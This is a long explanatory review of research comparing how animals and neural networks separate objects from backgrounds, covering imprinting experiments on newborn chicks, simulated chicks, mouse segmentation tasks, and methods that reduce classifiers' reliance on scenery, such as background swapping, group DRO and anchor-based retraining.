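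The researchers doubt that the two species' visual systems differ enough to explain this. The monkeys were born in captivity and, apart from some wildlife documentaries, had seen little of which animals live where. They had also spent years looking at photographs for juice, and may have come to treat pictures as collections of features rather than depictions of real things. Earlier training could also have taught one monkey to rely on scenery, because it had learned to pick out animals in photographs where natural scenery probably went along with the rewarded answer. The pairings in the new experiment were random, so this habit would not have earned the monkey extra rewards, but it would not have lost it many either.

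If that's right, the monkeys had learned a shortcut very like a network's. But two animals are weak evidence about a species, and they did far more trials (16,800 and 18,750) than any one person (1,300).

More recently, in *The Impact of Scene Context on Visual Object Recognition*, Zafer (2024) varied the amount, quality and congruency of the context around objects and found very similar patterns of success and failure in people and monkeys. Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of other monkeys, which had not been trained to recognise objects in context, explained only part of the similarity. The rest may come from changes that training makes to that area, or from other parts of the brain.

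### How fair are the comparisons?

Almost all of these experiments limit how long people can look, so the results reflect a person's first glance. A network processes the whole picture without a mask or a time limit. Seijdel and colleagues report that backgrounds affect people less without a mask, so the losses measured with a mask probably overstate how much backgrounds affect people in daily life.

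The number of possible answers also affects how much accuracy falls. Suppose a viewer recognises 90% of objects on congruent backgrounds and 70% on incongruent ones, and guesses at random otherwise. With 1,000 labels, accuracy falls by about 20 points. With four labels it falls from 92.5% to 77.5%, or 15 points, and with two it falls from 95% to 85%, or 10 points. A 4-point loss on "animal or not" therefore reflects a larger drop in recognition than a 4-point loss on ImageNet.

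Experience is harder to correct for. People have watched cars drive away while the street stays put, which teaches them to tell objects from background in a way that still photographs can't easily do. Results from the captive macaques suggest that such experience matters, but nobody raised them to test this. The direct comparisons also used older networks, AlexNet, VGG and the ResNets, which date from 2012 to 2015. None of these studies compared people with a recent vision transformer or a vision-language model, so they can't show how people would do on the composites on which current models lose 9 to 19 points.

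Still, the losses in people and networks can be roughly compared. By the guessing formula, the 3.6-point loss that Collet and colleagues measured in people corresponds to failing to recognise about 7% more of the objects. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's background gap of 6.0 points, with nine possible answers, also comes to about 7%. The tasks differ too much for the match to mean much. The difference in viewing conditions seems more informative, since people lost that much when they saw a faded grey cut-out for only 50 milliseconds, while the network had a full view of a clear one in colour.

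In that sense, people and monkeys seem to differ from networks largely in degree. Context influences all three, most of all when the view of the object is poor, but it influences networks this strongly even in pictures that a person would find easy. The experiments with planted cues are the best reason to suspect a difference in kind, because people ignored small cues that a network readily adopted, though they did use a large and obvious cue such as colour. Showing people and current classifiers the same composites, and varying how long people could look, would help settle whether people's loss of accuracy disappears with time or only shrinks.

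## Can an animal recognise an object against a background it has never seen?

People and macaques may use backgrounds differently from networks because of what they have seen or because of how they learn. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know everything an animal has seen and train a network on the same things. This is impossible with most newborn animals. A baby monkey or rat depends on its mother, so it sees her and the nest long before anyone can test it.

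A chick can walk on its first day and doesn't need a parent to survive. Wood and Wood (2015) argue in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that this makes chicks better suited than primates, rats or pigeons to studying how object recognition begins. Researchers can hatch a chick in darkness and move it straight into a bare chamber with two screens, so that the only objects it ever sees are the ones they show on the screens. In Wood and Wood's experiment, three images of an object from viewpoints 15 degrees apart were enough for chicks to learn to recognise it from other angles.

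### One object on one background

In *One-Shot Object Parsing in Newborn Chicks* (2021), Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether chicks can separate the first object they see from its background. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail. Each of 35 chicks lived alone in a white chamber 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with screens on two opposite sides. For five days, the chick saw one object, which turned once every 15 seconds in front of one picture of natural scenery. Two objects and three backgrounds gave six rearing conditions.

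The experiment relies on imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving thing, normally its mother, and stays close to it. The chick therefore needs no training to show which object it recognises. After the five days, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed a new one, and the chamber automatically recorded where the chick spent its time:

score = time near the familiar object / (time near the familiar object + time near the new object)

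A chick that spends 12 minutes near the familiar object and 6 near the new one scores 67%, and a chick with no preference scores 50%. Chicks wander, so they are unlikely to score 100%. Even when the other screen was blank, they spent an average of 84% of the time by the familiar object, and individual chicks ranged from 68% to 93%.

The researchers then combined familiar and new backgrounds in four ways. The table shows which object a chick should prefer if it relies on the object itself, and which if it relies on the background.

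| Background of familiar object | Background of new object | Chick follows the object | Chick follows the scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | New | Familiar object | Familiar object |
| New | Familiar | Familiar object | New object |
| Familiar | Familiar | Familiar object | No preference |
| New | New | Familiar object | No preference |

During the first five days, the chicks had always seen the object and its background together. In the cow and camel example, a few cows on sand gave the network some training signal for the animal's shape, but the chicks had no such exceptions. Only the object's turning distinguished it from the still scenery.

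The chicks followed the object, scoring well above 50% on average in all four conditions. They recognised it equally well on familiar and new backgrounds. They also recognised it after the researchers had turned it 30 or 60 degrees to the side.

Garimella and colleagues state that all the chicks solved the task, but they report individual scores only for the test with a blank screen. In the weakest of the four background conditions, the average score was at least 1.2 standard deviations above 50%. If the scores followed a bell curve, up to about one chick in nine could have scored 50% or less. The evidence is therefore strong for chicks as a group, but it is less clear that every chick solved the task.

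The 2021 study also found that chicks need motion cues to develop this ability. A still object and the still scenery behind it form one flat pattern of colours, but when the object turns, its parts change together while the scenery stays the same. Motion alone can reveal a shape. *Mom's shadow* describes experiments in which chicks recognised familiar shapes in displays of random dots that look solid only when they move.

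How an object moves also affects how well a chick learns to recognise it. Wood and Wood (2016), in *The development of newborn object recognition in fast and slow visual worlds*, asked whether chicks need experience with slowly changing objects. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* summarises this line of work as showing that objects must change slowly and smoothly. If an object moves too fast while a chick is learning it, the chick forms a distorted memory of it and can't reliably recognise it from new angles.

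Samantha and Justin Wood concluded in 2021 that development before hatching gives the brain a bias towards objects. This is compatible with the need for motion, because a chick may hatch ready to treat parts that move together as one object, but it can't do so until it sees something move.

### Simulated chicks in a copy of the chamber

Garimella and colleagues trained networks under the same conditions in which these chicks were raised. They call their method a newborn embodied Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. A network passes this version if its scores fall within the normal variation among chicks.

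The researchers used a video game engine to build a virtual copy of the chamber and put a simulated chick in it. A camera in its head produced 64-by-64-pixel images. One network, the encoder, turned each image into a list of numbers, and a second network used the list to choose the next movement. The simulated chick could walk forwards or backwards, turn, and tilt its head up or down.

Real chicks imprint without any outside reward, but these networks needed one. At every step, the simulated chick received a reward equal to the share of its view that the object filled:

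reward = object's height × object's width / area of the view

If the object was 32 pixels high and 32 wide, the reward was 1,024 / 4,096 = 0.25. Walking towards the object made it look larger and increased the reward. A standard reinforcement learning method then adjusted the networks to make rewarded movements more likely. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers then froze the networks, to imitate the end of the imprinting period, and gave each simulated chick 1,080 tests. They trained five simulated chicks in each of the six rearing conditions, or 30 for each learning system.

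| Learning system | Reason for trying it | Simulated chicks that learned to approach the object |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 3 layers | Simple starting point | 30 of 30 |
| ResNet-10 | Larger encoder | 30 of 30 |
| ResNet-18 | Still larger encoder | 28 of 30 |
| Motion-sensing eye | Responds to change, as the retina does | 26 of 30 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Remembers earlier images | 30 of 30 |
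| Ten times the training | Networks sometimes find a general rule late | 26 of 30 |

Almost all the simulated chicks imprinted, but none solved the recognition task. The three-layer networks scored at chance both when the two objects were on the familiar background and when they were on new backgrounds. The other systems depended on the background in the same way.

The simulated chicks scored at chance when both objects were on the familiar background, which suggests that they had mostly learned to follow the background and knew little about the object. When Garimella and colleagues plotted the encoders' responses to test images, the images also grouped by background instead of by object. The researchers describe the networks as having wrongly linked the object's features with the background's. But a network that had learned the object and background as one combination would probably still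 have preferred the familiar object in this test, because only one of the two pictures would match that combination.

The reward probably encouraged walking towards the scenery instead of the object. Both always appeared on the same screen, so walking towards either earned about the same reward. The scenery was also the easier target because it looked the same whichever way the object was turned. The real chicks' upbringing didn't discourage this shortcut either, so they must have followed the object because of how they learn or something already present at hatching.

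A shortage of training images doesn't seem to explain the failure. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) estimate that if a brain learns from ten images a second, a newborn animal receives 864,000 in its first day. At that rate, a chick would receive about 4.3 million in five days, or fewer allowing for sleep. The simulated chicks failed after 1 million steps of ordinary training and also after 10 million steps in a longer version.

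More surprisingly, the motion-sensing eye didn't help. It subtracted each blurred grey image from the next and applied a threshold to the differences. For an observer standing still, this removes the scenery and leaves the turning object. But when a simulated chick walks or turns its head, the edges of the scenery shift too, so they reappear as it approaches the screen. To use motion properly, the chick would have to work out which changes its own movement had caused. This may be why the eye didn't help, but Garimella and colleagues don't report testing this explanation.

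They also tried encoders with far more visual experience than any chick, including DINOv2, the outlining network Segment Anything, and a network trained on first-person video. Simulated chicks with these encoders failed too, even though parts of some encoders correctly separated the object from the background. The researchers suspect that the simulated chicks fail at selecting which features to act on rather than at finding them. The transformers that found an object but then gave another label failed in a similar way. Better features may not help if the reward doesn't favour the object's features over the scenery's.

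Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited number of networks, and that the simulated chicks had simple bodies and a single goal. Real chicks also get hungry, thirsty and curious. Garimella, Pak and colleagues describe a public version of the test in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Visual Parsing*. Other researchers can use it to test their own networks, and can choose between two objects, a ship and a fork.

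### Networks that matched chicks from new angles

The same laboratory has reported much better results for networks on a different test. In the original experiment, chicks spent a week with one object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees, with no scenery behind it. They then chose between that object and a new one, shown from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of which they had never seen. Lee and colleagues report that the chicks scored 79% from the familiar angles and 69% from the new ones.

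Lee and colleagues recorded 10,000 images from a simulated chick moving at random in each of four rearing environments, and used them to train ResNet-18 networks without labels. They then froze the networks and trained one new layer on labelled images of both objects. Two contrastive methods, which train a network to match altered copies of the same image, produced networks that did about as well as the chicks, even when the new layer was trained on images of each object from only one range of angles.

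Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, got a similar result with vision transformers, which don't have a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about space. Their transformers learned from the order of the images. For each image, training raised its similarity to the two that followed within 300 milliseconds and lowered its similarity to the rest of the batch:

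loss = −log [(exp(*s*₁/0.5) + exp(*s*₂/0.5)) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ/0.5)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the similarities to the next two images, and the sum covers every other image in the batch. If there are six others, including those two, and all are equally similar, the loss is −log(2/6), or 1.10. If the next two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other four have 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34. Successive images of a turning object show slightly different views of it, so this training tends to make the network respond similarly to its different views.

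In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested five methods of training ResNet-18 without labels. The scores ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, and a smaller 10-layer network reached 88.9%. But networks with random weights also scored between 60.1% and 76.1% once they had a final layer trained with labels, and the deeper ones did better. Much of the success on this test can therefore come from the convolutional design and the final layer, without any learning from the chamber.

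The scores of chicks and networks also measure different things. A network's score is the share of single images it labels correctly. A chick's score is the share of trials, each 20 minutes long in this experiment, in which it spends more time with the familiar object than with the new one. If a chick recognised its object in only 60% of glances, and the majority of 25 independent glances decided each trial, it would be right in about 85% of trials. But a chick that recognises its object perfectly may still go to inspect the new one, which could lower its score. These studies show that networks can learn to recognise an object from new angles with a chick's visual experience, but they don't show that networks see as accurately as chicks.

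### Why did the networks pass one test and fail the other?

The most obvious difference is the background. A network that can't separate an object from its background is at no disadvantage when that background is blank.

The final layer may matter just as much. In the tests of new angles, that layer learned from labelled images of both objects, including one that the chicks first saw during testing. The simulated chicks had no labels and never had to choose between two objects during training. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer recovered much of the information about the birds that the original network had failed to use. The same might be true of the simulated chicks. Researchers could check by freezing their encoders, training a new final layer on labelled images of the objects against one background, and testing it on another. If that layer recognised the objects, the encoders would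 have learned about them, and the failure would come from how the simulated chicks chose their movements. The plots that grouped images by background make this less likely, but they reduce hundreds of numbers to two and can hide smaller differences.

Learning to link successive images isn't enough by itself for an encoder to recognise objects against new backgrounds. Garimella and colleagues also trained encoders this way, using 80,000 images from each rearing environment, but simulated chicks with these encoders still largely depended on the background. The loss formula suggests this is because successive images share their scenery as well as their object, so a network can make its responses to them similar without separating the object from the scenery.

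Active movement isn't a simple explanation for the difference either. The networks that succeeded learned passively from a camera that moved at random, while the simulated chicks that failed chose their own movements. The reward may even have made their experience less varied, because it encouraged them to walk up to the screen and stay there.

*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) provides some support for this idea. The researchers trained transformers on 80,000 images of what a simulated chick would see in a chamber containing one object, then checked whether the networks grouped new objects by shape or colour. Untrained networks grouped them by colour, while trained networks grouped them by shape. When the researchers limited where the chick could look or move, the networks saw fewer different views and did not learn to group by shape. However, a network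 can group objects by shape without being able to separate them from scenery.

### Experience before hatching

Even a chick that hatches in darkness has had some experience, because waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retina before it hatches. These waves help to organise its visual system, and standard networks have no equivalent stage.

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves with settings based on recordings from chicks. They trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of the waves, again by linking images that were close in time. The early layers became sensitive to edges, and the later layers began to group objects by shape instead of colour. Some abilities that seem innate in a newly hatched chick could therefore come from learning inside the egg.

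In 2021 the laboratory concluded that prenatal development builds in a bias towards objects, but its more recent work puts greater weight on general learning. In *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, the summary of a talk given in March, Wood (2026) argues that perceptual abilities can emerge when flexible, general-purpose networks are combined with suitably structured bodies. The studies of angles, shapes and edges fit that view, but none shows a network passing the 2024 background test. A network trained first on retinal waves and then on one object against one background would be a natural candidate for that test.

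Most of this evidence comes from one group, which ran the chick experiments, built the simulations and chose the reward. Repeating the background experiment in another laboratory, with different objects and a reward that didn't favour the scenery, would make it easier to tell how much of the gap comes from the networks themselves.

### Mice, monkeys and moving textures

Chicks use motion to learn where an object ends, but some mammals seem unable to do this. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, trained mice to find a square patch on a patterned touchscreen. The patch and the background moved back and forth in opposite directions, and the mice got water for touching the side of the screen, left or right, that had the patch.

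This opposite motion is a very reliable clue. As an object moves, its front edge covers parts of the background and its back edge uncovers others, which happens only at a real boundary. A change of texture is less reliable because a sharp change can also occur within a single object, such as at the edge of a shirt pocket.

The researchers used three kinds of pattern. In the first, the patch had stripes at right angles to those of the background. In the second, the stripes ran in the same direction but were offset. In the third, the patch and background both contained random noise with a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, so the patch was hard to see unless it moved. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which mice learned a few patterns and then saw new ones of the same kind.

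| Pattern | Mice after training | Two macaques, first session | Mice's loss on new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed stripes | 88% after 7 days | Over 90% | 2.5 points |
| Stripes out of step | 77% after 9 days | Over 90% | 6.6 points |
| Natural noise | 71% after 13 days | Over 90% | 20.6 points |

Luongo and colleagues then tried to teach four mice the noise task more gradually, changing the stripes into noise over 26 sessions. Three learned it, but they averaged only 60% correct on seven new noise patterns, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers showed the old patterns without motion, the three mice still scored 87%. They had memorised which side to touch for each of the four training patterns and were ignoring the motion.

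Treeshrews, which are small mammals but not primates, failed on new noise patterns, as the mice did. Macaques succeeded, and so did mouse lemurs, which are small primates. People could also find the moving patch whatever its texture. Without motion, macaques still had no trouble with stripes, but their performance on noise dropped sharply. Luongo and colleagues conclude that the mice were limited by how they separate objects from backgrounds, rather than by poor visual acuity that made them miss the motion.

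Earlier studies had found that mice can separate a figure from its background when the two have stripes of different orientation, and some reported that neurons in mouse V1 responded differently to figure and background. In the 2023 results, mice likewise learned quickly to find crossed stripes and coped well with new ones. But they apparently can't use motion to find a boundary when the texture doesn't show it. A mouse can tell where a texture changes without knowing whether the change marks the edge of an object.

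Recordings from the mice's brains showed the same limit. The combined activity of many neurons revealed the patch's position when the pattern was striped, but not when it was natural noise. A simple network that passed signals only forwards, with no separate segmentation step, reproduced both the behaviour and the recordings. On this task, mice are more like a standard image classifier than like a monkey.

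The mice also took a shortcut by memorising the four patterns, which got them water nearly as reliably as finding the patch would have. The macaques and mouse lemurs could have memorised their training patterns too, but they learned a rule that worked on new ones. This task is quite unlike the chicks', because the mice had to find a patch of texture rather than recognise an object. Mice use vision to hunt and to escape from danger, so they might do better with a moving insect than with a moving square of noise.

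Rats can recognise objects, but they don't seem to do it the way people do. In a 2023 paper, Anna Schnell, Hans Op de Beeck and others used a convolutional network to help design a task for 11 rats and 45 people. Both species learned to tell the objects apart and succeeded with a variety of new pictures, but they mostly found different pairs of objects hard. The rats' results best matched the network's late convolutional layers and partly reflected simple properties such as brightness, while the people's results were closer to the fully connected layers that follow. Rats and people can therefore reach the same right answer for different reasons, and a rat that relies partly on brightness may be easier to mislead when the light changes.

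## What makes classifiers less dependent on the background?

The chicks recognised an object on new backgrounds after seeing it in front of only one. Networks haven't matched this, but people can give them more help than the chicks had by changing the training pictures, the penalty that training reduces, or the way the network represents a picture. They can also train larger networks on more data. Cropping around the object and retraining the last layer help too, as earlier sections described. A layer that adapts to light as photoreceptors do solves a different problem, because it leaves the background in the picture.

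### Training on random backgrounds

If grass appears behind cows and camels equally often, it can't help a network tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues applied this idea by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 composites with randomly chosen backgrounds. They trained other copies on the original photographs and on composites with two other kinds of background. The table gives each network's accuracy on four test sets.

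| Training pictures | Original photographs | Own-class background | Random background | Next class's background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Own-class composites | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Random composites | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Next-class composites | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |

Training on random backgrounds reduced the background gap from 20.2 points to about zero. Xiao and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and 22.3 points on backgrounds from the next class, although the accuracies they list imply a gain of 18.0 points on random backgrounds. The network also did little better than guessing when the object was missing, so it had learned almost nothing about which backgrounds go with which class.

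The network trained on randomised backgrounds lost 12.7 points on ordinary photographs, but most of this loss seems to come from the cutting and pasting. The network trained on own-class composites lost 10.9 points on the same photographs, even though it could still learn to use the scenery. Randomising the backgrounds added only 1.8 points to the loss. Better cut-outs, or a mixture of composites and ordinary photographs, might therefore avoid much of it.

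The last row shows why the backgrounds need to be random, not just unusual. When every fish appeared on a background from the next class, that background became a reliable sign of a fish. The network did well on pictures with the same mismatch and badly on everything else.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Making these composites requires an outline of every object. Xiao and colleagues used a program that started from ImageNet's bounding boxes, but many collections have no boxes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, June 2026) describes a way to get usable outlines from a few hundred labelled pictures.

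They tested it on Waterbirds, the composite bird images used in the last-layer experiments. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this collection. Its training set has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

If test pictures had the same mix, a network that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

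Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, starts with a person dividing each of 287 pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and marking the squares that contain part of the bird. This took one person a little over four hours. A small network then learns to mark the squares in the remaining pictures. The method applies a strict threshold to the network's output to cut out the bird without much scenery, and a looser one to remove the whole bird from the background.

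A generative network fills the hole left by cutting a bird out of a photo. During training, the program repeatedly rotates, resizes and moves a bird, then pastes it onto a filled background from a randomly chosen class. This method needs no labels for whether a background is land or water. Replacing the generated scenery with the background's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

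A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds, and AutoBackSwap raised this to 93.0%. When the researchers removed all 240 mismatched pictures from the training set, leaving every bird on its usual background, ordinary training scored 33.4% and AutoBackSwap 92.2%. A vision transformer gave similar results. AutoBackSwap can make its own mismatched pictures, so it doesn't need the training set to contain any.

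Average accuracy didn't fall either, but Waterbirds is a poor test of whether ignoring the background lowers it. The test set shows each kind of bird on land as often as on water, so a network that ignores the background loses no useful information. None of the study's large gains was measured on ordinary photographs. The Waterbirds test pictures are composites, much like those that AutoBackSwap creates for training, and the two other collections consist of computer-generated dogs and vehicles. On the vehicles, ordinary training scored 9.5% in the worst group, while AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%, and 90.1% with exact outlines.

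The labelling can also go wrong. When Roder and Schweighofer marked a square as bird only if the bird filled it completely, accuracy fell sharply, presumably because wings and beaks remained in the backgrounds. Marking every square that contained any part of a bird did little harm. Common alterations such as blending pictures, pasting in patches from others and changing colours are no substitute for the method. They lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% when the training set had no exceptions.

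### Penalising the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues left the pictures alone and changed the penalty instead. Let *L*₁ to *L*₄ be the average penalties in the four groups of birds, *n*₁ to *n*₄ the numbers of pictures in them, and *n* the total. Ordinary training lowers

(*n*₁*L*₁ + *n*₂*L*₂ + *n*₃*L*₃ + *n*₄*L*₄) / *n*

while group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lowers

max(*L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, *L*₄)

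Suppose the average penalty is 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.10 for waterbirds on water, 0.30 for landbirds on water and 1.20 for waterbirds on land. The ordinary average over all training images is 0.084. Halving the penalty for waterbirds on land would lower it only to 0.077, because that group has so few images. The group DRO penalty would fall from 1.20 to 0.60, so training concentrates on that group until another becomes the worst.

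This can fail because a large network can memorise all 4,795 training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The penalty is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by either stopping training early or adding a strong penalty on large weights.

| Training conditions | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
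|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The rise from 6.7% to 86.0% in the last row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made ordinary training much worse. A fairer comparison is between each method's best worst-group accuracy, which was 60.0% for ordinary training and 86.0% for group DRO. That is a gain of 26 points, with average accuracy 4.1 points lower. With the strong penalty on weights, the gain was almost as large and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Under standard conditions, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 16.9 points, so Sagawa and colleagues' statement that it did no better than ordinary training under those conditions is true only of their tests on faces and text.

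Group DRO needs a background label for every training picture, though not for the pictures it later classifies. Someone must therefore suspect in advance that the background is a problem and decide which kinds of background to label. The method also needs training pictures in every group, because changing the groups' weights can't help if, for example, there are no pictures of waterbirds on land. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, below that of ordinary training. With last-layer retraining, it fell even further, from 90.7% to 15.1%.

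For chat models, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* proposes a penalty that makes a model forget some links between objects and scenery. One version sorts pictures by whether the object is there and whether its usual surroundings are. It keeps pictures of the object without those surroundings, and uses pictures of the surroundings without the object for forgetting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

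−log *p*(right answer, kept pictures) + *λ* log *p*(false report, forgetting pictures)

where *λ* sets the strength of the forgetting. Because log *p* has no lower limit as *p* approaches 0, training can keep lowering the second term and damage other abilities in the process. Two gentler versions of the penalty compare the model with its original self to limit this.

In the study, models falsely reported objects less often after training, and their overall performance was the same or better in most tests. Training changed only the language model and its connection to the vision network. The vision network itself stayed frozen, so training could teach a model to use the visual evidence differently, but not to detect an object that the vision network had missed.

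### Object plus background

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, looked at how the vision network itself describes an object and its background. In May 2026, they reported that a vision-language model's embedding of a composite, the list of numbers it compares with text, is close to the sum of two others, one for the object alone and one for the background alone. They measured this with

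*S* = cos(*v*ₒᵦ, *v*ₒ + *v*ᵦ)

where *v*ₒ is the embedding of the object, *v*ᵦ that of the background and *v*ₒᵦ that of the composite. A score of 1 means that the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Over 300,000 composites, the average for similar-sized transformers was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet's labels and 0.66 for DINOv2.

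Some of the 0.91 score may not come from adding. Zaazou and Thomas note that vision-language models put all natural pictures in a narrow cone, so even unrelated pictures have similar embeddings. If three unrelated pictures had pairwise cosines of 0.7, *S* would already be 0.76. Measuring *S* with the wrong object or background would show how much of the 0.91 is specific to the right pair.

If the sum is a fair description, a strong background can outweigh a correctly represented bird, as it did in the last-layer experiments on Waterbirds. Take embeddings with only two numbers, the first pointing towards "waterbird" and the second towards "landbird":

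duck = (3, 1)

forest = (1, 4)

duck in forest = (3, 1) + (1, 4) = (4, 5)

With the duck in the forest, the classifier chooses "landbird" because it scores 5 and "waterbird" scores 4. If the forest were fainter and added only 0.5 to "waterbird" and 2 to "landbird", the totals would be 3.5 and 3, and the classifier would correctly choose "waterbird".

Averaging an object's embeddings over different backgrounds makes the classifier less dependent on the background. Suppose a lake has the embedding (4, 1). The average of forest and lake is (2.5, 2.5), which favours neither answer. The average embedding of the duck on both backgrounds is (5.5, 3.5), so the classifier chooses "waterbird". With many random backgrounds, every object's average contains almost the same background term, so that term can't help distinguish between objects.

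Zaazou and Thomas built a training stage on this idea. A frozen copy of the network first computes an object's embedding on several random backgrounds and averages them to get a target, which they call an anchor. They then train a second copy on new composites of the same object, lowering

loss = 1 − cos(embedding of the composite, anchor)

so that the object gets nearly the same embedding wherever it is. The result is a general vision network for one broad kind of object, such as birds or vehicles. For a particular task, a user adds a final layer and trains only that.

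The researchers tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. The original CLIP network with a new final layer had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5%, and the network retrained with the anchor method reached 91.8%. A control copy, trained on the same composites by ordinary classification, reached 71.4%. Across four versions of CLIP, the control's accuracy ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while the anchor method's always exceeded 91%.

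The method needs few objects. With only 50 cut-out birds, each on at least 16 backgrounds, worst-group accuracy stayed within 3% of the result with about 5,000 birds. The cut-outs needn't be very precise either. Trimming too much off the bird or leaving a rim of the old background lowered accuracy by only a point or two, but using whole rectangles instead of outlines lowered it from 91.6% to 82.5%.

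It's less clear that the additive structure explains the success. With only one background per anchor, and therefore no averaging, worst-group accuracy was still 87.1%, compared with 92.1% for 16 backgrounds. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random targets, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, the network scored 90.2% on Waterbirds. Most of the gain there seems to come from making the network give the same answer on many backgrounds, which AutoBackSwap also does.

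The anchors mattered on real photographs. In tests on two pairs of similar birds, the network trained with random targets had worst-group accuracies of 11.7% and 7.1%, so it had lost much of what it had learned about birds. With proper anchors, the method beat the original networks by more than 10 points. In a separate test on photographs of cars and trucks, it beat CLIP by 30 points, although the composites had included no trucks.

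The retraining also made the network much worse at recognising places. The original CLIP named 93% of classrooms correctly, while the retrained network named none. Accuracy fell from 92% to 1% for canyons and from 95% to 65% for alleys. This may not matter for a wildlife survey, but it would matter to anyone using the same network to describe whole scenes.

### Do larger models and collections solve the problem?

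Some evidence suggests that larger models trained on more data learn to separate objects from scenery without these methods, which might make the methods unnecessary. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about four times as many ordinary photographs, its accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 75.6%, compared with 71.5% from training on random backgrounds. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also improved.

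But this network had the 14.3-point background gap reported earlier, whereas training on random backgrounds removed the gap. Training on more photographs made the network better at recognising objects in general but did not stop it from using the background.

*From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better than smaller ones at telling real examples of a class from pictures that merely contained something associated with it. The larger models were also better at rejecting unrelated pictures, so their advantage here too may be mostly a general improvement. The same study found that CLIP was less easily misled by such associations than classifiers with a final layer trained on labels, but more easily misled by ambiguous names and by writing in the picture.

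Results on Waterbirds are less encouraging. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and text, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, trained on 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background. This suggests that design can matter more than a thirtyfold difference in the amount of data. It doesn't prove that extra data hurts, because the two models differ in design as well as in data.

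Zaazou and Thomas also compared CLIP networks of the same size trained on four different web collections, including CLIP's original 400 million pairs and the much larger LAION-2B. To each network they added a final layer trained on birds that always had matching backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 19.6% to 22.3%, and the LAION-2B network scored lowest. The test is harsh, because the background predicted the label as well as the bird did during that layer's training, but the larger collection hadn't made the bird stand out more.

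Using CLIP without any training on the birds avoids this difficulty but creates another. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for a very large CLIP model, lower than the 51.3% that Zaazou and Thomas report for a much smaller one, though the two teams worded the labels differently. The words "waterbird" and "landbird" may be part of the problem, since each contains the name of a background, and *From What to How* lists compound names among CLIP's common sources of error. On the generated pictures of dogs, where the labels are breeds, the same large model had a worst-group accuracy of between 79.6% and 92.4%.

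Telling a model to ignore the background can help. The chat model Qwen3-VL had a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% on Waterbirds with that instruction and did much worse without it. Even with the instruction, it scored below an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that had seen a few exceptions in training, which reached 74.9%.

Real photographs avoid both pasted edges and artificial labels. In 2024, Qizhou Wang and others released CounterAnimal, a collection made to test CLIP models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with common surroundings and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models did reasonably well on the first set and significantly worse on the second, though they had trained on far more varied pictures than those in ImageNet.

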